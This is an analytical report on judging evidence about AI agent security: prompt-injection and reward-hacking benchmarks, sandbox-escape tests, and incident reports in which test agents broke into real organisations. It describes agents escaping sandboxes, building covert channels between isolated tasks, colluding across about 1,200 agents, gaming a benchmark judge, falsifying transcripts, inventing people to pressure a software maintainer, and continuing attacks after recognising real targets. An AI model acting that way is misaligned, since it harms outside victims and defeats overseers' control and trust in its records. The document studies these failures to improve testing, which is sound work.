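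The table applies the comparability checklist to the live competition and to the benchmark results in Anthropic's card.

| What to match | Prompt injection competition | Later benchmark in Anthropic's card |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Same scenarios, except that three models without vision skipped the eight that need it | Same 28 scenarios |
| Attacker's skill and effort | One pool of people, who chose their own targets | Same 1,130 attacks |
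| Static or adaptive attacks | Adaptive | Static |
| Number of attempts | Uneven | 1, 10 or 15 for every model |
| Unit counted | Successes per attempt | Chance of at least one success |
| Safeguards on or off | Off, at Gray Swan's request | Off for Claude, unknown for other developers |
| Judge | Same checks for every model | Not given |
| Choice of goals | Same goals | Same goals, with attacks selected because they worked on several models |
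| Model version and settings | Thinking off, except for three models | Thinking on |

Most rows match within each column, which makes this comparison much better than one between two system cards. The main mismatch in the benchmark column is safeguards. The testers ran Claude without them but reached the other developers' models through public endpoints, the connections ordinary customers use, which may include safeguards. Any such safeguards would have helped the other models, and Claude still did better, so the mismatch does not undermine its lead.

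Anthropic had other advantages, however. It proposed the original competition, advised on its design, and received the successful attacks on its own models. Its advantage over OpenAI and Meta is probably small, since they were partners too, but it could be larger over developers that had no part in the competition.

A tester using a public endpoint may not know which model is answering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how several outside organisations tried to test Claude Fable 5 and found that it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, it fell back to the weaker model every time. These tests measure the product customers receive, which is useful to buyers, but the scores may not belong to the named model.

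Safeguards could also account for part of the tracker's gap between open and closed models, including the difference between 94.3% and 2.3%. Gray Swan did not say in its announcement which safeguards were on. An open-weight model hosted by someone else comes without its developer's classifiers, while a closed model's service may include them. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that a company hosting an open model itself needs to know how that model behaves by default. If the insurance company planned to host Nemotron itself, 94.3% would be the relevant figure. It implies that very roughly one attack in six, or more, works on the first attempt.

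A high rank on one of the tracker's benchmarks is weak evidence of a high rank on the others. Another benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 models led on the injection benchmark, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash model hacked the reward in 62.8% of cases.

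### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies published their findings that August.

OpenAI tested for hallucination (confident false statements), jailbreaks and scheming. According to The AI Track's *OpenAI and Anthropic Cross-Evaluate AI Models for Safety, Alignment, and Misuse Resistance*, the scheming tests used 13 multi-step environments that Apollo Research helped design. Anthropic placed OpenAI's models in long, high-stakes simulations to see whether they would misbehave or help someone do harm.

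Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in the other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons, and that some jailbreaks worked better on Claude than on OpenAI's models. Claude also refused up to 70% of the questions in the hallucination tests. Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than its own models, which is its most credible finding because the company had no commercial reason to report it.

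Anthropic said that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks with external tools. This is a risk when a company has developed its test software around its own models, and it would bias the comparison in the tester's favour. OpenAI cautioned that the tests were not full-scale threat models. Anthropic also wrote, in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, that designing test scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". A fair comparison therefore has to run both companies' models through the same company's tests, rather than set OpenAI's score for Claude against Anthropic's score for GPT-4.1.

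The exercise depended on goodwill between competitors. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic revoked another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of service, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic said he wanted joint testing to happen "more regularly", but this was not a commitment to repeat it. Anthropic's comparison with OpenAI's models in July 2026 used their public endpoints, so it needed no help from OpenAI.

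### The tester's customers

Gray Swan sells testing and monitoring to the developers it ranks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists four Gray Swan tests among the outside checks on its Beam model before release. Two of them, an injection test and a reward hacking benchmark, address subjects that the tracker also covers. A developer that buys private tests like these can fix weaknesses before the public ranking appears. This may make its model safer, but the developer has also had practice that others lack.

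Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also lets others reuse the results. The Nvidia result counts slightly in Gray Swan's favour, because Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks and its model still came last on prompt injection. However, the injection benchmark was not one of those 12.

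A company that sells protection also benefits from alarming results. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) summarises the injection competition for Gray Swan's customers and ends by inviting them to book a product demonstration. This incentive would tend to raise every model's measured attack success rate, so it matters more for estimating how often attacks succeed than for ranking the models. UK AISI and CAISI, which have nothing to sell, hold the competition's full data and could run the complete benchmark to check Gray Swan's ranking.

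## Direct tests of the isolation around an agent

Gray Swan's competitions measure how often an outsider can mislead an agent. The insurance company's procurement head also wants to know what a misled agent could reach, and whether it could escape its sandbox. Testers can study this directly by putting a capable agent in a sandbox, telling it to escape and recording how far it gets.

The result of a sandbox test depends on both the sandbox and the agent attacking it. If the agent stays inside, the sandbox may be strong or the agent may be a poor attacker. A tester can learn more by keeping one fixed and varying the other. UK AISI and the University of Oxford built a fixed set of flawed sandboxes and tried different models on them, while the AI search company Perplexity tried nine models on its own sandbox.

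### Eighteen flawed sandboxes

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark with 18 public tasks. In each task, the model works inside a container, which walls off a program but shares the host computer's kernel (the core of the operating system). To succeed, the model has to read a file outside the container. The researchers tell it that escape is the goal, but not which flaw they have planted.

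A successful escape could be dangerous, so the researchers ran each container inside a virtual machine, which would still confine a model that got out of the container. During development, models found four unintended routes that bypassed the planted flaws, and the researchers closed them. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* presents these routes as a sign of how easily gaps appear even when a security-conscious team designs the setup.

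The judge is a simple rule that checks whether the model submitted the exact text from the file. This was a good choice because DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 86.7% of its failed runs.

In the first round, each model ran each task five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, GPT-5.2 in 27% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. The sandboxes were the same for every model, so a developer could make its sandbox look much safer by testing it with a weaker model.

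Escape rates also varied with the flaw. The large models escaped most of the time when the flaw was a common configuration error that a security professional could exploit in under half an hour. On tasks of medium difficulty, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time. No model solved any task at the two hardest levels. AISI estimates that a task at the hardest level would take an experienced professional one to two hours.

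GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, so its lower rate is surprising. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also gave up before using all its tokens in 92.3% of its failures, and about 46% of its runs contained language that resembled a refusal, so it may instead have been less willing to attack. A sandbox that holds against a reluctant model might not hold once someone persuades that model to attack.

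Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Many runs cost only about a dollar each, so an attacker can afford a longer run or many more runs. Marchand and colleagues warn that failure within one budget doesn't rule out success with a larger one.

### Two findings that did not last

The hardest tasks remained unsolved for about two months. In a revised version of the paper, Marchand and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five runs. They had also raised the limit to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original. The higher limit can't fully explain the result, because Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the same limit and each failed in 30 to 32 runs, compared with 14 for Mythos Preview.

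The public benchmark no longer distinguishes the best attackers from one another because it is too easy for them. AISI has kept another set of tasks private, and those may still distinguish them.

AISI also reported that every successful breakout exploited a flaw that was already public. This was weak evidence that the models couldn't discover new flaws, because the researchers had planted only known ones, which gave the models easier ways out. Soon afterwards, in July 2026, agents used a previously unknown flaw, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Developers therefore can't rely on installing updates promptly and configuring systems carefully alone.

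SandboxEscapeBench can't show how likely a model is to escape from a well-configured sandbox, because every sandbox in it has a flaw. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat an ordinary container as insufficient by default, and cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that recommends at least a virtual machine with a container inside it.

The benchmark can also serve as a positive control for other sandbox tests by showing that the attacking model can escape from flawed containers. It is only a partial control for tests of virtual machines, because it excludes attacks on the software that runs them.

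### Perplexity's 108 attempts

In July 2026 Perplexity introduced SPACE, a sandbox for Computer, the company's agent for multi-step work. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine with its own operating system, so it has the kind of boundary the British guidance recommends.

Perplexity published a test of SPACE in September. Nine models made 108 attempts. None of the models left the virtual machine, but four reached a network address that the sandbox should have blocked. Perplexity fixed the fault, and the attempts failed when repeated.

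If the attempts were independent, the exact 95% upper bound on the escape rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/108) ≈ 2.7%

But 108 attempts by nine models are probably not independent. If a model doesn't know how to get out of a virtual machine, it will fail on its twelfth attempt for the same reason as on its first. In the extreme case, each model's attempts stand or fall together, which leaves nine trials:

1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 28%

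The design effect gives the values in between. The table assumes that Perplexity divided the attempts evenly, 12 to each model.

| Correlation between one model's attempts | Effective number of trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 108 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 51 | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 16.5% |
| 1 (stand or fall together) | 9 | 28.3% |

Unlike the 2.7%, the 28% is an upper bound on the share of models of the same kind that might be able to escape, about two in seven, not on how often any one of them escapes. Even counting only nine independent trials may overstate the evidence if some of the models came from the same developer and share its training methods.

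The bound also assumes that the nine models are a fair sample of those that will run in the sandbox. According to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026), Computer used more than 19 models when SPACE launched, so the test can't have included all of them. Models that refuse to attack, as GPT-5.2 often did in SandboxEscapeBench, would further reduce the effective number of trials.

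### No escape from what?

Perplexity's result of zero depends on counting the edge of the virtual machine as the boundary. If the boundary is the list of permitted network addresses, four of the nine models crossed it. At least four of the 108 attempts (3.7%) therefore succeeded, which is more than the 2.7% upper bound for leaving the virtual machine. If each model counts as one trial, the 95% interval for the share of similar models that could reach a blocked address is about 14% to 79%.

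The network boundary may matter more to the insurance company, because an agent can send out confidential files without leaving its virtual machine, as the Claude Cowork leak showed. The edge of the virtual machine matters more to a cloud provider that runs several customers' agents on one computer, because an agent that got out might reach another customer's data.

The same ambiguity affects SandboxEscapeBench. Mythos Preview's perfect score means it escaped every container, but a model that escaped its container was still inside the outer virtual machine. A tester who counted only escapes from the virtual machine would have recorded none in the same runs.

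In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the model's own attacks had crashed the sandbox. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because it would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act. This is reasonable for a test of whether an agent can get out, but a company that needed the machine to keep running would consider the crash harmful.

The repeats after Perplexity's fix show that the repair worked against those attempts. But the repeats are static attacks, and models that found one route to a blocked address might find another if they could adapt to the repair.

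The distinction between boundaries tends to get lost when others report a test result. Punto Informatico's *Perplexity SPACE* reports that no tested model escaped the sandbox using techniques like those in the July attack on Hugging Face, but it doesn't mention the blocked address. It also says that agents can use files and tools without the risk of escaping onto the internet, which is a stronger claim than the September test supports.

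### Publishing the sandbox's code

On 15 October Perplexity released SPACE as open-source software. Albergotti (2026), in *Perplexity to give away its AI security software*, reported the company's claim that the tool can keep AI agents contained. The release is not a test result and adds no trials to the 108.

It does let other people produce results. A security researcher can read the code for mistakes, and a customer can run the sandbox with its own settings and attack it with a model that didn't exist in September. An outsider could also plant a flaw to check that a test would catch it. This comes closer to the conditions for a fair contest that Schneier set out in the 1990s, because Perplexity no longer controls who attacks or what counts as a break.

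Attackers can also read a sandbox's published code. This is a weaker objection than it may seem, because a sandbox that is safe only while its design is secret will probably become unsafe after a leak. A more serious limitation is that publishing the code doesn't ensure that anyone examines it. Until outsiders report what they examined and how, publication gives a buyer only a chance to obtain evidence.

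The parts of SPACE may also deserve different levels of trust. SPACE runs its virtual machines on Firecracker, which, as Marchand and colleagues note, large cloud providers already use for isolation. Perplexity's own code for managing those machines is newer and has had less outside scrutiny.

Releasing SPACE also increases the number of configurations in use. Punto Informatico reports that Akamai has launched it on its cloud platform and that CoreWeave has published a setup guide for its own. Menow's *Perplexity ouvre SPACE, l’outil qui isole le code exécuté par ses agents* points out that services on the host computer keep the privileges they need to manage the virtual machines, storage and network, so whoever installs SPACE has to secure those services as well. The quick-start guide uses development credentials that should be kept away from production secrets. A hurried installation could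 therefore contain the kind of configuration error that models exploited reliably in SandboxEscapeBench, and Perplexity's September result would not reveal it.

### OpenAI's attack on copies of its own infrastructure

OpenAI published a much larger test on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company strengthened the isolation around its unreleased models, then used some of its most capable models to attack that isolation. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026), the attackers included an internal model and the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber. They worked in teams and tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary and communicate between isolated environments.

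The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI наладили скрытую связь через кэш процессора* reports that the agents attacked isolated copies of the research infrastructure and used hundreds of billions of tokens. That is at least several hundred times the limit in the first round of SandboxEscapeBench, which allowed each model at most 225 million tokens across all its runs. The agents also received the infrastructure's source code, its settings, and documentation that described possible weaknesses. In most of the communication tests, OpenAI also told them which channel to try or gave them a protocol to use.

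The agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

Comparing this result with Perplexity's is as unreliable as comparing results between system cards. Nobody got out of SPACE, but that may not make it the stronger sandbox. OpenAI's attackers had an enormous budget and a description of their target's likely weak points, and either could account for the difference. Knowing the weak points can help a lot. In SandboxEscapeBench, telling Opus 4.5 about the planted flaw roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, although the same hints made little difference to GPT-5 in longer runs.

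OpenAI's test is a search for failures, so its successes prove that certain routes existed but don't give a rate. Calculating a rate would require the number of attempts, not just the total number of tokens. The successes also don't show how likely a model would be to find the same routes during ordinary training, without the source code or an instruction to look for them. Tom's Hardware reports that most of the communication channels were slow and hard for models to exploit.

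The design has one feature that other developers could usefully copy. Some of the tests assumed that the inner protections had already failed. They started with an agent outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of its host, to see whether it could still reach the internet. The chance of a full escape through two layers is

P(full escape) = P(inner layer fails) × P(outer layer fails, given that the inner one has failed)

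An agent that starts inside both layers will rarely test the outer one, because it has to break the inner one first. Starting some agents beyond the inner layer measures the last term directly and can require far fewer trials. If 299 independent trials against each layer all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 1% for each layer and 0.01% for a full escape, with a joint confidence of at least 90%. Attacks on both layers together would need almost 30,000 trials to establish the same 0.01% bound at 95% confidence. The smaller number of trials is enough only if the second set starts from the position that a successful attacker would have reached.

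OpenAI states that these research environments differ from those in which customers use its released models. The procurement head therefore can't use the test as evidence for or against the agent she might buy. The test is mainly useful to OpenAI, which needed to know about weaknesses before it resumed training its most advanced models.

### Later models, other settings and missing isolation

Each of these results applies only to the attackers available at the time of the test. SandboxEscapeBench is the clearest warning, because its results went from "no model can do this" to a perfect score on the public tasks in two months. A vendor that tested its sandbox in September with the best models then available has no result for the models that its customers will run next spring. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect stronger security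 controls alone to be insufficient as agents become more capable. Repeating the test with each new model would help, but testers can use only the models they can obtain, and outsiders can't obtain a model that a developer is still training.

The results also depend on settings that a customer may change. Adding one permitted address or connecting one shared folder creates a different sandbox from the one in the report. The insurance company's technicians might do both in the first week, because the claims agent needs the address to open a garage's website and the folder to read a policy file.

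A developer can also have a good sandbox and fail to use it. All these tests begin with an agent inside a working sandbox, or with a fault that the testers chose. They can't detect a run launched with the isolation switched off or with an open connection to the internet, as happened in some of Anthropic's evaluations in 2026. Finding such mistakes requires checking each environment before the agent starts and monitoring the network traffic while it runs.

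## Reports of real containment failures

Containment can also fail outside planned attempts to break a sandbox. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI all disclosed cases from the summer of 2026 in which agents attacked other organisations' systems without anyone intending it. Such a report shows that a failure was possible. To learn more from it, readers need to know who noticed the failure, how long that took, how many other runs could have failed in the same way, and what earlier evidence had suggested about containment.

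### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The best-documented case began with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In July OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent had its own isolated environment, but they all shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

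OpenAI had received several warnings about that service. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs had reached the internet through it by 26 May, and an internal team noticed disallowed internet access around the same time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents kept their access until their traffic crashed the service on 4 July.

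OpenAI then took the service offline, blocked the routes it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production workers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

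OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents tampering with its own infrastructure, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the intrusion. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

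The victim therefore detected the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI needed the victim's evidence to recognise its own agents. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker monitoring, OpenAI might have repaired its infrastructure after the 19 July alert and not learned about the outside victim until much later.

The case also shows how misleading a description of a sandbox can be. OpenAI described its environment as isolated, with controlled network access. Its own alerts, which had been accumulating for weeks, were much better evidence about whether the isolation worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

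### What METR added

On 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report, the outside evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The two reports agree on the main dates, the role of the shared service, and the unreleased model's responsibility for most of the attack. METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to that model and about 5% to Sol. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate investigations, because METR worked from OpenAI's records and OpenAI drew partly on METR's findings.

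METR's main contribution was to establish how far the agents had worked together. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A test that puts one agent in one sandbox, as SandboxEscapeBench does, would not reproduce this kind of failure.

METR also reported that the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers to the benchmark, but wrongly believed that an automated judge would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by an unintended method. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how that judge worked, rather than a search of Hugging Face's datasets for answers, as Fortune (2026) had described it in July.

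On METR's account, OpenAI would have achieved little by keeping the answers off the internet, because many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete honestly. That step would have removed the temptation only if the agents had wanted the answers. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, a design mistake that helped to cause the containment failure.

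METR's third finding, which affects how far anyone can trust an incident report, was that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. The ones METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. It found no case of an agent deleting evidence afterwards, but could not rule one out. Because there was so much material, METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of it. METR caught some of the resulting errors only after some time.

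OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. METR therefore did not check OpenAI's account of the warnings in May, the decision to let the June run continue, or the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. The public has to rely mostly on that account to judge whether OpenAI should have acted sooner.

The list of affected organisations may also be incomplete. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI updated its first description of the incident to include limited use of four accounts on outside services. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentioned researchers' claim that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed.

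### Why "three in 141,000" is not a failure rate

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own cyber evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into three real organisations. All three happened in environments from Irregular, an outside testing firm. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet.

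In the most damaging incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

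Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, which sounds reassuring. But the figure combines two different probabilities:

P(breach) = P(outside reachable) × P(breach, given that the outside is reachable)

The first probability depends on how carefully people set up the environments, and the second depends on the model and the task. A run with no internet connection can't produce a breach of this kind, whatever the model does, so it provides no evidence about the model's behavior, and including it in the denominator only makes the rate look smaller.

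Anthropic describes the 141,006 runs as ones in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". That appears to mean runs worth checking, and Anthropic does not say how many had an open connection. The three incidents involved six runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. Without the number of runs that had an open connection, readers can't calculate how often Claude commits a breach when a sandbox is open. The rate would be 0.01% if 60,000 runs had an open connection, 1% if 600 did, and 10% if 60 did.

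A later experiment suggests that the rate could be high in some circumstances. In September Anthropic published a follow-up that recreated elements of the incidents in simulation, including a task deliberately designed so that its only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts at that task, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. These rates aren't estimates for real deployments either, because the task had no legitimate solution and the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

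Anthropic's July count also missed an incident. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set left out of the July search, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, thousands of times lower than the July rate. The rate fell because such an incident was unlikely in most of the added transcripts, so the drop is not evidence that Claude became safer.

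The wider search did find all four known incidents again, which makes it a partial positive control. If those four are typical and independent, a 95% lower bound on the share of incidents that the search would catch is

0.05^(1/4) ≈ 47%

A search that missed half of all such incidents would still have found all four of these about one time in 16. Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the search, so even 47% may be too high.

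### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. Claude had kept describing the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude believed it. By September the company had rerun the models from points within the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now writes that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that the company should not have inferred so much from the model's own statements.

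The July report also included a somewhat reassuring result. The internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped on its own when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran that case, the model continued the attack most of the time. Anthropic later described the original result as possibly "a lucky outcome", which is right because it came from a single trial. With one stop in one trial, the 95% confidence interval for how often the model would stop runs from 2.5% to 100%.

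Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this severe. They had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. The company has since added one. It also checked whether other defences would have helped. It found that the classifiers in auto mode, the configuration in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated too.

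### One testing firm, three developers

Irregular, based in Tel Aviv, also ran the tests behind incidents at Meta and OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta told one of its models to hack a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Meta blamed Irregular for allowing internet access. OpenAI disclosed its case on 4 August, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). That case is separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

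Three developers reported the same problem within a few weeks. If one testing firm's mistake caused all three cases, the reports are weak evidence that the problem is widespread, because they are close to a single observation of how often testing firms leave a connection open. They are better evidence about the models, because once the connection was open, models from all three developers attacked real organisations. The testing firm's error does not explain why none of them stopped at the limits of the exercise.

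The shared cause also makes it unfair to compare these developers with one that never hired Irregular. A developer with no such incidents may have more cautious models or may have used a different contractor.

Irregular's account leaves the number of incidents unclear. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the firm gave no total and used words such as "several" and "a handful". Irregular argued that the public disclosures came from one evaluation scenario and were "not materially separate incidents", but then described internet access as a problem behind many incidents at several organisations. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that the two statements could not both be true. Anthropic's description supports him, since each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

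Woodward also questioned whether the proposed remedy fitted the cause. Irregular gave three explanations for the clash of names: human oversight, the obscurity of the real website, and the possibility that someone registers a matching address after a test has been written. It proposed rechecking environments regularly, which would directly address only the last. An outsider can't tell from the post which explanation is correct.

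### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report* is much clearer about how many runs were made. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute tested seven models on a cyber challenge in 122 runs, with the internet deliberately open and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

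Because the outside was reachable throughout, 10 in 122, or 8%, is a meaningful rate for these models on these tasks. It is roughly 2,000 times the rate of six in 141,006 that a careless reader might take from Anthropic's review. Most of that gap probably comes from the different denominators, though UK AISI's tasks were also hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules.

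Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting actions exaggerates the evidence, because most of them were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It is better to count runs, of which nine involved Mythos 5 and one involved Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
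| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If the runs were independent, the probability of a gap this large between Mythos 5 and Sol arising by chance is about 2%, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small counts. Both models had the same tester and had their classifiers off, so this comparison meets more of the checklist than most comparisons between developers.

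But the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the public internet for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had. If just three had gone wrong by themselves, the comparison would be three in 43 against one in 35, and chance alone would favour Sol by at least that much about two times in five. Readers cannot rank the two models with any confidence unless UK AISI shows which runs came after the first agent's messages and which had the faulty prompt.

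The five other models had 44 runs between them, an average of fewer than nine each. Even nine clean runs are consistent with a true rate of up to 28%, which is higher than the measured rate for Mythos 5, so their clean record is almost no evidence that any one of them is safer.

### Broken, left open or opened on purpose

News coverage often described all these cases as escapes, but only OpenAI's agents had to break through a boundary meant to isolate them. At Irregular the boundary was missing by mistake, and at UK AISI the testers had removed it deliberately. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular insisting that its case was not a "sandbox escape", and UK AISI says the same about its own.

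The distinction determines what each incident is evidence of, although it makes no difference to a company whose database an agent has read. The Hugging Face case shows that a particular sandbox was too weak for particular models, which is what planned sandbox tests check for. The Irregular cases show that several organisations failed to notice an open sandbox, but not how strong a closed one would have been. UK AISI's case is not evidence about isolation from the internet, because there was none. Its virtual machines did keep the agents away from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

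The failures called for different fixes. OpenAI needed stronger barriers and a faster response to alerts. Irregular and its customers needed somebody to check for a connection before each run. UK AISI decided to make testers justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and to monitor the agents while they work.

The cases are more alike in how the models behaved. In all of them, agents went beyond what their testers had intended while pursuing an assigned task. The conditions were also unusual, because the agents had been told to hack something and lacked the safeguards on released products, whereas the insurance company's claims agent would be filling in forms. These incidents therefore can't be used to estimate reliably how often the claims agent would attack a stranger's computer, but they are good evidence that a vendor shouldn't rely on the agent's restraint if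 the isolation fails.

### Delay and detection

Most of the public argument about delays in publishing failures has been about how quickly an organisation discloses a failure once it knows. In several of these cases, the organisation took much longer to learn of the failure than to disclose it.

| Case | Who noticed | From breach to discovery | From discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days for OpenAI | 1 day |
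| Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | About three months for the earliest | 6 days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR | About seven months | Weeks |
| UK AISI's runs | UK AISI's security team | Up to 3 days | 7 days |

The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the intrusions themselves. They might never have found out without a search prompted by a competitor's bad news. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July, told the two organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

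OpenAI's single day looks much less impressive if "discovery" means the first sign that agents were getting out, rather than the moment when somebody connected them to a named victim. An internal team had seen agents with disallowed internet access around 26 May, but the public did not hear about those training runs until August.

The Next Web points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A shorter deadline would not have revealed Anthropic's January incident any sooner. A deadline alone could discourage a company from looking, because searching old transcripts costs money and may uncover something it then has to report.

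### Counting incidents by developer

The total number of these cases is a poor basis for ranking developers, because databases of AI incidents don't agree on what to count. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, covers the Irregular cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together. Anthropic would count four incidents, or seven runs, for itself alone. UK AISI's case can be counted as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. The attack on Hugging Face can be counted as one incident, about 700 agents or, going by the daily totals that Dubach added up from Hugging Face's report, 17,613 actions.

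Agreeing on a unit would not be enough, because a tally leaves out every failure that nobody found or published:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

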